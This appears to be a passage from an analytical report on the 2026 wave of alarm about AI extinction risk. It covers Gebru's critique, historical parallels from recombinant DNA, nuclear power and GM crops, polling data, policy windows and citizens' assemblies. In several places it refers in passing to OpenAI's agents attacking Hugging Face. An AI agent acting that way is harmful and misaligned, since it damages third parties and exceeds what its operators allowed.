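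Even when time is limited, alarm about extinction need not distract from AI's present harms, because it can bring new attention to AI as well as redistribute existing attention. Suppose a parliamentary committee plans four days of hearings on AI, all about present harms. If campaigners persuade it to spend two of those days on extinction, present harms lose half their time. If the alarm instead leads the committee to hold eight days of hearings, split equally between the two subjects, present harms still get four days.

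The available evidence gives little sign that existential risk has drawn much attention away from AI's other harms. In the 27-country study of news coverage, only about 7% of articles on AI's harms were about existential risk, so it can't have displaced much coverage of the others. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and other present harms while vetoing the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that search interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction increased.

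None of these examples shows what would have happened without the warnings. Newsom might have signed more laws on present harms, or fewer. Extinction also received much more attention in September 2026 than in the period these studies covered. Researchers could count hearings, bills and articles about particular present harms, such as discrimination in lending, before and after Coxon's resignation, and compare the counts with those for a subject unrelated to AI. Funding would need a separate test, because a foundation with a fixed budget has to take money from one programme to expand another.

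*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. The paper adds that choosing between future and immediate harms does little to identify the people affected, particularly in poorer countries.

### Timnit Gebru's argument

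The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who worked at Google and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes the best-known case combining these accusations. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that company leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent, then lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

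According to Gebru in the podcast *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), the warnings contain a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She connects the latest warnings to planned share sales and defence contracts. She also recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He replied that AI could kill every human, but climate change would not. Gebru thinks this kind of fear preoccupies billionaires because little else threatens them.

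Gebru had been making versions of this argument since at least 2023. Some of the responses to Coxon in September 2026 are relevant to it, even when they don't mention her. Marcus agrees with her that extinction talk has made it harder to deal with real harms. But he thinks Coxon, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can describe what many people there believe. If Marcus is right, the coded message explains at most part of the extinction talk, because employees would have no reason to repeat it to one another in private.

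The claim that AI systems are faulty has also become harder to use as a general answer to the alarm, because a useless system could not have carried out the Hugging Face attack. Software can be both unreliable and dangerous, so a chatbot's mistakes do not show that more capable systems will be safe.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why private companies should have such power over the human future. People could ask that whether they believe the warnings or consider them advertising.

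Most of the replies don't refute Gebru's point about existing laws either. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" AI turned the Hugging Face attack into a story about unpredictable machines, when it was also a failure of OpenAI's security. A court could decide whether OpenAI had been negligent without deciding how likely AI is to kill everyone.

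## What alarm did in earlier technology debates

Genetic engineering, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops all alarmed the public, but with different results. Those results depended at least as much on costs, existing law and who had the power to refuse the technology as on how frightened people were.

### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge review board

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, often to put into bacteria. In 1973, researchers at a conference on the subject decided to warn the public that organisms carrying it might endanger health. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that *Science* and *Nature* published their warning in 1974, in a letter in which leading molecular biologists agreed to put off some experiments.

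Some scientists resented the delays that caution would cause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an early meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California that precautions would slow cancer research and that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

When scientists, journalists and lawyers met at Asilomar in 1975, they discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should. They agreed to match the precautions to the hazard, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research in the United States, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and also relied on strains of bacteria unlikely to spread to people.

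The researchers were working with bacteria and viruses, but the public was hearing about something more dramatic. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that connected the research to the old idea of engineering humans, even "armies of obedient slaves".

The argument became local when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On 8 June 1976 a weekly newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of a creation that "turns around to destroy the creator". A residents' committee wrote that a nuclear accident would at least be "swift and merciful", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Other objections were more practical. Scheffler writes that Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

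In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan's letter to the council, explains his choice of members. He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and few who knew the subject had an open mind.

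Sullivan instead appointed local residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. None had experience of biology research, according to Cambridge Day. They had to decide only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, and they left the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering aside.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council turned almost all the board's recommendations into law the next month, banning P4 work and creating a permanent biohazards committee. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci voted for the new rules after his proposal for a complete ban failed. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total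 delay to research at seven months.

The divided council got a unanimous answer from a board whose members had no stake in the research. But the board was not the only influence on opinion. During the moratorium, Harvard and MIT scientists set up stalls in the street and invited council representatives into their laboratories.

The board did not end fear either. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, a former board member told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". Opposition had faded by 1982, when nobody came to object to Biogen's plans to expand. By then the company was offering jobs and tax revenue to a city that had lost much of its industry. Even Vellucci had changed his mind. The head of another company, the Genetics Institute, recalled him promising in private to "roast" the firm at a public hearing, even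 though he wanted it in Cambridge.

The board's more lasting contribution was a set of rules that companies could plan around. Biogen chose Cambridge partly to be near Harvard and MIT, but also because the city had already debated the research, while nearby towns were unpredictable. In 1981, officials in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, refused the Genetics Institute a permit and seemed ready to ban the research altogether. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own regulations, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

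Scheffler argues that local regulation helped the industry grow. But California's companies also did well, often by looking for more lenient towns, so the industry could grow without strict rules. The Boston cases better support the weaker claim that strict rules need not drive an industry away.

The Harvard geneticist George Church thinks the fear was both "overblown and under blown". He says people worried almost entirely about accidents and ignored the possibility that somebody would misuse the technique on purpose.

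### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study of how American media had framed nuclear power since 1945. At first the media mainly presented it as progress, with the technology that had destroyed cities now going to supply them with electricity. When the Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, journalists paid little attention. During the 1970s other frames became common. Some presented nuclear power as a technology that nobody could control, and others as a business whose owners and regulators the public could not trust.

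These frames already existed when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. *Time* magazine put the words "Nuclear Nightmare" on its cover. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, journalists then looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened the same frames, and the trend began to reverse only in 2001. Framing only partly explains the difference in coverage, because the accident at Three Mile Island was more serious than the one near Detroit. But opponents of nuclear power had been developing their case for decades. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* identifies four successive versions of it over 34 years, starting with "Pandora's Box".

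The decline in reactor construction in the United States began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the fear that followed the accident cannot fully explain it. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about thirty years. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high and reactors were costing far more than planned.

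After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators demanded safety changes, and many half-built reactors took even longer and cost even more to finish. Some of the cost that drove utilities away from nuclear power was therefore a result of alarm over the accident, which makes it hard to say how much of the industry's decline was due to cost and how much to alarm.

Other countries responded to the same accidents differently. France, where a state-owned utility was replacing oil with nuclear power, kept building through the 1980s. In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy had shut down its last reactors by 1990.

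### The British press and GM food

British newspapers covered GM food intensely for a short period in February 1999. *Science in the Media*, from Parliament's science advice office (POST), summarises a study of the coverage between January and June that year. On 12 February the *Guardian* published a letter from 22 scientists who supported Arpad Pusztai, a researcher whose unpublished work suggested that GM potatoes harmed rats. GM food was front-page news for the next seven to ten days.

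Several newspapers were openly or implicitly campaigning against GM food. These papers published about as many articles on it as others did, but they raised new issues earlier, used more dramatic headlines and gave more space to commentary. Science and technology reporters wrote 10% of the news articles over the whole period, compared with 32% by political reporters, and wrote none on the two days when the story broke. This fits Nisbet and Huge's point that a subject can become more controversial when it moves beyond the science pages.

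People already had reasons to worry about GM food. The government had handled "mad cow disease" (BSE) badly, and 13% of the articles on GM food mentioned BSE. American companies had also begun shipping GM soya to Europe in 1996, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it.

The newspapers were probably following public opinion as well as leading it. In surveys collected in Ipsos' *GM Food*, opposition was already 58% in June 1998, eight months before coverage peaked. Opposition fell from 56% in February 2003 to 36% that summer, while support went from 14% to 13%. Most of the people who stopped opposing GM food appear to have become neutral or unsure. The wording of the questions changed slightly after 1998 but was the same in both 2003 surveys.

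### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003, the British government held a national debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. An advisory commission had recommended the debate after protesters attacked fields where the government was testing the crops' effects on wildlife. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes a six-week debate with more than 600 public meetings, open to anyone. The organisers estimated that 20,000 people came, and they received more than 36,000 feedback forms.

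They also recruited 77 people from a range of backgrounds who were not actively involved in the issue. These people met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and keeping diaries, then met again.

Those who volunteered their views were strongly against GM crops. Of those who returned forms, 54% wanted British farmers never to grow them, according to an extract from the official report published by the campaign site GMWatch (*Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report*, 2003). *New Scientist* reported that observers at meetings counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person (Coghlan, *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, 2003).

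Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, commissioned a survey of 1,363 people to check how representative these views were. The survey included the attitude statements from the feedback form.

| Statement | Agreed on feedback forms | Agreed in representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
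| GM crops could benefit consumers (on the form, through cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment (on the form, through fewer chemicals) | 14% | 44% |

The two groups largely agreed that there was too little evidence about health effects, but they differed much more on whether GM crops could do any good. Someone who listened only to the volunteers would have been right that the public was uneasy but would have greatly overestimated how many people rejected the technology. Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, drew a similar conclusion in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

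The recruited groups also wanted caution, but most preferred delay to a permanent ban. After two weeks they were more willing to accept that GM technology might have medical benefits and more worried about its risks. The official report said that people's attitudes became "harder" as they learned more, which leaves out their greater acceptance of the possible benefits. The groups had chosen much of their own reading, and most relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from people with an interest in the outcome. This made the exercise a poor test of how balanced information would affect people's views.

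The organisers described the small groups as a control on the open meetings and used them to argue that the wider public did not have completely different values. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged this in a letter to *Nature*. The groups included 77 people, too few to represent a country, and the organisers later put more emphasis on how the groups' views had changed.

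A House of Commons committee called the GM debate "an opportunity missed" (*Conduct of the GM public debate*, TSO, 2003). It blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline". The government's scientific and economic reviews came out too late to inform the discussion, and the results of the farm trials were not ready until the autumn. Many participants also suspected that ministers had already made up their minds.

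Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate had only a minor influence on policy. In March 2004 the government turned down GM oilseed rape and sugar beet because farm trials had found that the weedkillers used with them were worse for wildlife than conventional ones (Scientists for Global Responsibility, *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK*, 2004). The government gave conditional approval to one type of maize. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on growing it in Britain, complaining of "yet another open-ended period of delay" (CORDIS, *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*).

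Public hostility to GM crops probably mattered more than the official debate about them. Supermarkets withdrew at least one GM product, a tomato paste, during the controversy. A *Guardian* report reproduced in GMWatch's *Public suspicion forces GM rethink* said, citing anonymous sources, that ministers had come to think the political risks of introducing the crops outweighed the advantages. Britain ended up without commercial GM crops, but not because anyone had shown that GM food was unsafe to eat.

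### A useful alarm and an unfounded one

These cases had mixed results for the people raising the alarm, but two others were much clearer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases worldwide. The layer is now slowly recovering. It helped that only a few companies made most CFCs and that they could develop substitutes.

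In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested, based on a study of 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. The resulting alarm drove vaccination rates in England down from about 92% to 80% over the following years, and measles returned. In 2002 a Danish study of more than 500,000 children found no link, and the *Lancet* eventually retracted Wakefield's paper.

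Researchers could settle both questions with measurements, by testing the air over Antarctica and by comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. No comparable measurement exists for extinction risk from AI.

### The argument from failed predictions

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) argues that people should be sceptical of the alarm about AI because so many earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong. One of his examples is that after the First World War, a British prime minister and others expected the next war to wipe out European civilization. Another is the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was "moving ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Instead, the Cold War ended almost without violence.

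This record is strong evidence against confident predictions of catastrophe and much weaker evidence against predictions that gave it a small chance. Suppose experts had made 20 independent predictions, each giving a catastrophe a 50% chance. If those estimates were right, the chance that none would happen is about one in a million, so 20 predictions without a catastrophe would show that the experts were badly wrong. If each had given a 10% chance, there would be a 12% chance of no catastrophes, so the same outcome would be unremarkable.

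Mueller complains that people who now give AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade will be able to say they were "90 percent right" if it doesn't. He is correct that surviving the decade would prove little. Someone who started out thinking that risks of 10% and 0.1% were equally likely to be the right estimate would, after surviving, still give the higher figure a 47% chance of being right. But any small probability is hard to test this way, and that doesn't make the estimate false.

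Another objection is that people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record that the warnings were right. Any historian would therefore find a perfect record of survival, whether the past risk was large or small.

Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn about past dangers from humanity's survival, given that we could not have observed our own extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but still has good reason to think they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survival may be some evidence that past dangers were small.

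The objection is also weak against most of Mueller's examples. A world war fought with poison gas, or even a nuclear war, would probably have left survivors who could write about it, so we can learn something from the absence of such wars. We can also study close calls, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggest that the danger of nuclear war was real.

Some predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. A historian who counted only disasters would list the worst forecasts about the ozone layer as false alarms. Mueller himself quotes a *New York Times* editorial's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". This view is reassuring about what people can do, but it assumes that somebody persuades them to act.

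### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel is between the biologists of 1974 and the AI researchers who warn about their own work and want to continue it under better control. But the biologists mostly worked at universities, and many depended on NIH grants, so a single agency could make safety rules a condition of funding. AI companies raise their money privately and compete with one another. Even with recombinant DNA, the NIH's rules did not bind private companies, and cities such as Cambridge regulated some of them instead.

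Cities could do this because they had authority over public health and building work within their borders. Towns have similar powers over data centres, which is one reason local opposition could block or delay so many in early 2026. A town that refuses a data centre can protect its water supply and electricity prices, but its residents will be no safer from an AI system built elsewhere. A Harvard biologist made the same point about bacteria in 1976: "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world".

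The Cambridge board also had a question that ordinary people could answer in four months, because it concerned one kind of laboratory in one city. A similar board could probably judge whether an AI company's security was good enough. It would have much more trouble estimating the probability of human extinction, on which even experts disagree.

Distrust seems to carry over more easily. British shoppers judged GM food partly by what they remembered of BSE, and American journalists interpreted Three Mile Island through suspicions that were already common. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could similarly affect how people understand the next AI accident, even if its causes are quite different.

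For economic reasons, alarm is less likely to change what companies do about AI than it was with nuclear power or genetically modified food, unless it leads to laws that apply to all AI companies. American utilities had begun to abandon reactors before the public became alarmed, and British supermarkets lost little by replacing genetically modified tomato paste with ordinary paste. In both cases, alarm pushed companies towards something they could afford to do. Investors are still eager to fund AI, and a company that stopped developing it while its rivals continued would lose customers to them.

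## What waves of alarm change in opinion and policy

American opinion about AI barely moved in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, at least on the few questions pollsters had asked before in the same words. Politicians and AI companies reacted more visibly, but some of their actions were under way before he posted anything. The clearest change in opinion came in 2023 and has lasted much longer than the attention that came with it.

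### Concern since 2021

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023. It was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. Almost all of the increase happened within about eight months, though *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) calls it a steady rise.

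Those months began just after the release of ChatGPT and included the pause letter and the statement on extinction. The warnings may have raised concern, but people may also have grown more concerned from using a chatbot or reading about students who cheat with one. Pew's question does not distinguish between these causes. The question is also about daily life, so it is a poor measure of how many people fear extinction.

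Attention to a single event usually fades within about two weeks, but Pew's later figures show that concern was as high in June 2026 as in the summer of 2023. People can still say they are worried about a danger when asked, even after they stop reading about it.

Concern about some present harms is still growing. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase. A year-on-year comparison cannot show whether September's alarm added to the increase, but the dispute over data centres was already months old by then.

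### Polls taken during the alarm

Pollsters interviewed people for three national polls within three weeks of Coxon's posts. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe two of them. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) summarises the third, which the polling company Public First ran for the news site POLITICO.

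| Poll | Interviews | Adults | Subject of the question | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate" | None given |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | 36% negative in August |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | AI's effect on day-to-day life | 53% more harm, 34% more good | 55% and 34% in March |
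| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | None given |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the pollsters began asking the question in March, but the rise from August could easily be chance. If two polls have margins of error *m₁* and *m₂*, the margin for the difference between them is

*m = √(m₁² + m₂²)*

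The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 4.2 points, so the 3-point change is within it. On Quinnipiac's question about daily life, the share expecting more harm fell by 2 points.

These results make a large shift in general opinion unlikely. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development, so ignorance of the news does not explain the lack of change. But people could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their views of AI's current effects on society or its future effects on their daily lives.

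The questions about human survival would measure that fear better, but they have no earlier result to compare with. SmarterArticles nevertheless says that belief in the danger "rose on cue". Its earlier figure comes from an October 2025 YouGov poll, in which 53% of 1,770 adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably call the risk "moderate" and the outcome unlikely, so the wording alone could account for the ten-point difference between the two polls.

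Chapman University's annual survey of fears is even easier to misread. In October, Chapman reported that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time, with AI harming the political process in third place and AI hurting the economy in seventh. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) notes that Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, months before Coxon resigned.

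Most people wanted AI companies to be more cautious, though the share varied with the options pollsters offered. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be bad. In POLITICO's poll, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred carrying on. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A pause had the support of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters, although majorities of both groups saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

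The alarm may not explain this support. Participants in Engagious' first focus groups, which met in July and August, had already backed all six safety measures they discussed. Even in late September, Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

### How AI ranked before the midterm elections

Before the 3 November elections that would decide control of Congress, pollsters asked in several ways which issues mattered most. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the October results from Gallup and from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute. Lange's *Factbox-Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections* (2026) covers the final Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top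 of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) gives answers to an open question from July.

| Poll | Interviews | Question | AI or a related issue | Another issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 8–12 October | Is it among the most important issues for your vote? | AI, 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup | 1–19 October | Is it extremely important to your vote? | Data centre construction, 30% | Iran, 47% |
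| Reuters/Ipsos | 29 October–2 November | Is it very important, or the most important issue? | Limiting data centres, 42% | Keeping transgender women and girls out of women's sports, 38% |
| Pew | 6–12 July | Which one issue should candidates talk about? (no list) | AI, under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Gallup | September | What is the country's most important problem? (no list) | Technology, 1% | Government and poor leadership, 30% |

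About a third of adults counted AI among the most important issues when a pollster mentioned it, but very few named it unprompted. The percentages can't be compared across rows, because "extremely important" is a stricter standard than "very important". AI trails the leading issues by a wide margin in every row except the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where limiting data centres ranked slightly above a subject that has been prominent in American campaigns for years.

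Pew asked its open question two months before Coxon's posts, and Gallup began its September interviews a week before them, so neither can rule out a later rise. The best evidence from after the wave is PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

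AI also faced strong competition from other issues. According to Lange, fuel prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) found that inflation mattered more to Americans in early October than at any time in the four years it had been their top issue. In Wlezien's model of the most important problem, concern about inflation is enough to keep AI low in the ranking even if nobody has become less worried about AI.

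### How many people protested

Very few people have joined a protest about extinction risk. On 28 February 2026, the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug held what was then the largest march on AI safety. About 300 people walked through King's Cross in London, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. A march in February cannot show how people responded to warnings in September, though SmarterArticles uses the turnout to argue that those warnings changed what people believed but not what they did.

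The rally at Anthropic's share sale in San Francisco on 19 November is more relevant, and it drew only a little over 100 people. Comparing it with the London march is not fair, because the march was on a Saturday and the rally on a Thursday. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, said each of the group's protests had been bigger than the last. Turnout at similar events in the same city, before and after September, would better measure what the alarm changed.

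### Why so many worried people do so little

One explanation is that many people answer survey questions without holding a firm opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a group of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many of them had switched sides between interviews in a way that looked random. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion and had answered only because someone asked.

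In the POLITICO poll, 17% of adults, equivalent to about 45 million Americans, said it was almost certain that AI would someday destroy humanity. This result is hard to take literally. If only one in a thousand of those people had gone to a protest, there would have been 45,000 protesters. Some of them may have been expressing distrust of AI companies, or a general feeling that things are going badly, more than a considered forecast.

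SmarterArticles also finds it strange that people who fear AI keep using chatbots. This is weaker evidence, because one person giving up a chatbot would not noticeably reduce the risk of extinction, and so a sincere believer has little reason to stop.

A rival explanation is that people mean what they say but see no obvious way to act on it. Opponents of a local data centre, by contrast, can go to a planning meeting and ask the council to refuse permission, and many have done so successfully. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, as saying that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans opposed building a data centre near them, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Quinnipiac's September figure for overall opposition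 was almost the same, at 72%.

Timing also complicates this comparison. A data centre may raise its neighbours' electricity bills next year, while POLITICO asked about something that might happen "someday". People may oppose data centres more actively because they expect to lose something soon, and not just because they know where to object.

Voting is another form of action, but a voter who is very worried about extinction has little reason to base a vote on it when both candidates say they want safe AI. Low scores on questions about "your vote" may therefore partly reflect how candidates campaigned.

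The lack of an obvious way to act probably explains more of the low turnout at protests than weakly held answers do, because people do respond when someone gives them a simple task. In the British trial by Social Change Lab, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition. Weakly held answers probably explain more of the extreme figures, such as the 17%. Pollsters could test both explanations by interviewing the same people again after six months and offering a random half of them something specific to do. Many would change their answers if Converse's explanation is right, but if the problem is a lack of opportunity, their answers would stay the same and many would accept the offer.

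### Kingdon's policy window

A government can act on an issue that few voters consider a priority and ignore one that most of them worry about. To explain why, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that a major change becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the people in power are willing to adopt it. These conditions develop largely separately. A "policy window" is a short period in which they coincide and somebody can connect them.

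For example, in 1970 the cost of public health insurance in the United States was rising quickly, and the Nixon administration wanted a health initiative of its own. A doctor named Paul Ellwood already had a plan for prepaid medical groups, which he called health maintenance organisations. The administration took up the idea, and in 1973 Congress passed a law to support such organisations. If Ellwood had started designing the plan only after officials asked for one, they might have chosen something else.

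Policy windows can close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, fail at a first attempt and give up, or turn to another subject when the event that alarmed them leaves the news. The theory's main weakness is that a window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed. Applying the theory fairly to AI means looking for each of its conditions separately.

### What the September alarm found ready

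By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, senators from both parties had called the danger frightening, and 73% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September and formally unveiled it on 23 September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to SmarterArticles, it would ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. The bill went further than most Americans wanted, since more of Quinnipiac's respondents chose slowing down than stopping.

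Political will was the missing condition, at least for a ban. On 11 September reporters asked President Trump whether he was concerned about extinction. He said no, and that he worried the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win at AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for the fear, and soon afterwards he called it a hoax. Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

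Members of Congress had little electoral reason to take on that fight. In April, senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Some may have changed their minds in September, but they would have seen in the October polls that prices still came first. A law that most people say they support can fail because few voters treat the issue as a priority.

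### What the alarm caused and what merely followed it

The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill formally launched it after the alarm, but they had announced it five days before Coxon resigned. His posts therefore cannot have caused the bill, though they may have brought it more coverage or more supporters. Kingdon describes this order of events as usual, since advocates prepare a proposal and then wait for an occasion to promote it.

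The posts probably had more influence on what the companies said. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that companies should limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Landymore describes it as a call for the top US companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the essay's direction.

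Employees of AI companies had asked for support for "deliberately pacing" development in July, and OpenAI's chief scientist had favoured slowing down before Coxon resigned, so Amodei did not get the idea of slowing down from Coxon. But Amodei was publicly answering Coxon at the time, and three rivals endorsed his essay while the alarm was at its height. The alarm's most likely effect was to bring these statements forward and make it awkward for the other companies to stay silent. Their endorsements are weak evidence that any of them trained its next model more slowly as a result.

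Trump's remarks are a more direct effect, since he was responding to questions about the warnings. They did not mark a change in policy, because the administration already treated winning the race against China as a priority. The alarm may have made his position firmer by leading him to defend it in public, though he could have taken the same view anyway.

The link is weakest for the British prime minister's speech of 30 November, twelve weeks after Coxon's posts. In the speech, which the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said that Britain would seek an international agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Burnham had a reason to choose a theme for the presidency that autumn even if no American researcher had resigned. The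 alarm may have made AI a more attractive choice, but only the government's drafts or its officials' recollections could show that.

The voluntary safety standards of 29 September went further than any of these speeches and essays, because Trump and the companies both signed them. They needed no vote in Congress, and Trump could sign them while still calling the fear of extinction a hoax. The alarm may have helped produce them, but the main evidence for that is that they were signed only three weeks after Coxon's posts. They could also make a binding law less likely. If enough officials believe the standards have dealt with the danger, the opportunity will pass before Congress votes on anything stronger.

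## Citizens' forums and whether they calm debate

A well-run citizens' forum can make political opponents dislike each other less, at least by the end of the event, but it does not reliably make them agree. Forums on AI have mostly covered topics such as chatbots and parole decisions, so there is little evidence of how discussion affects fear of extinction.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on companies to limit how fast AI improves. Eleven days later, on 23 September, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a citizens' assembly on the question. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

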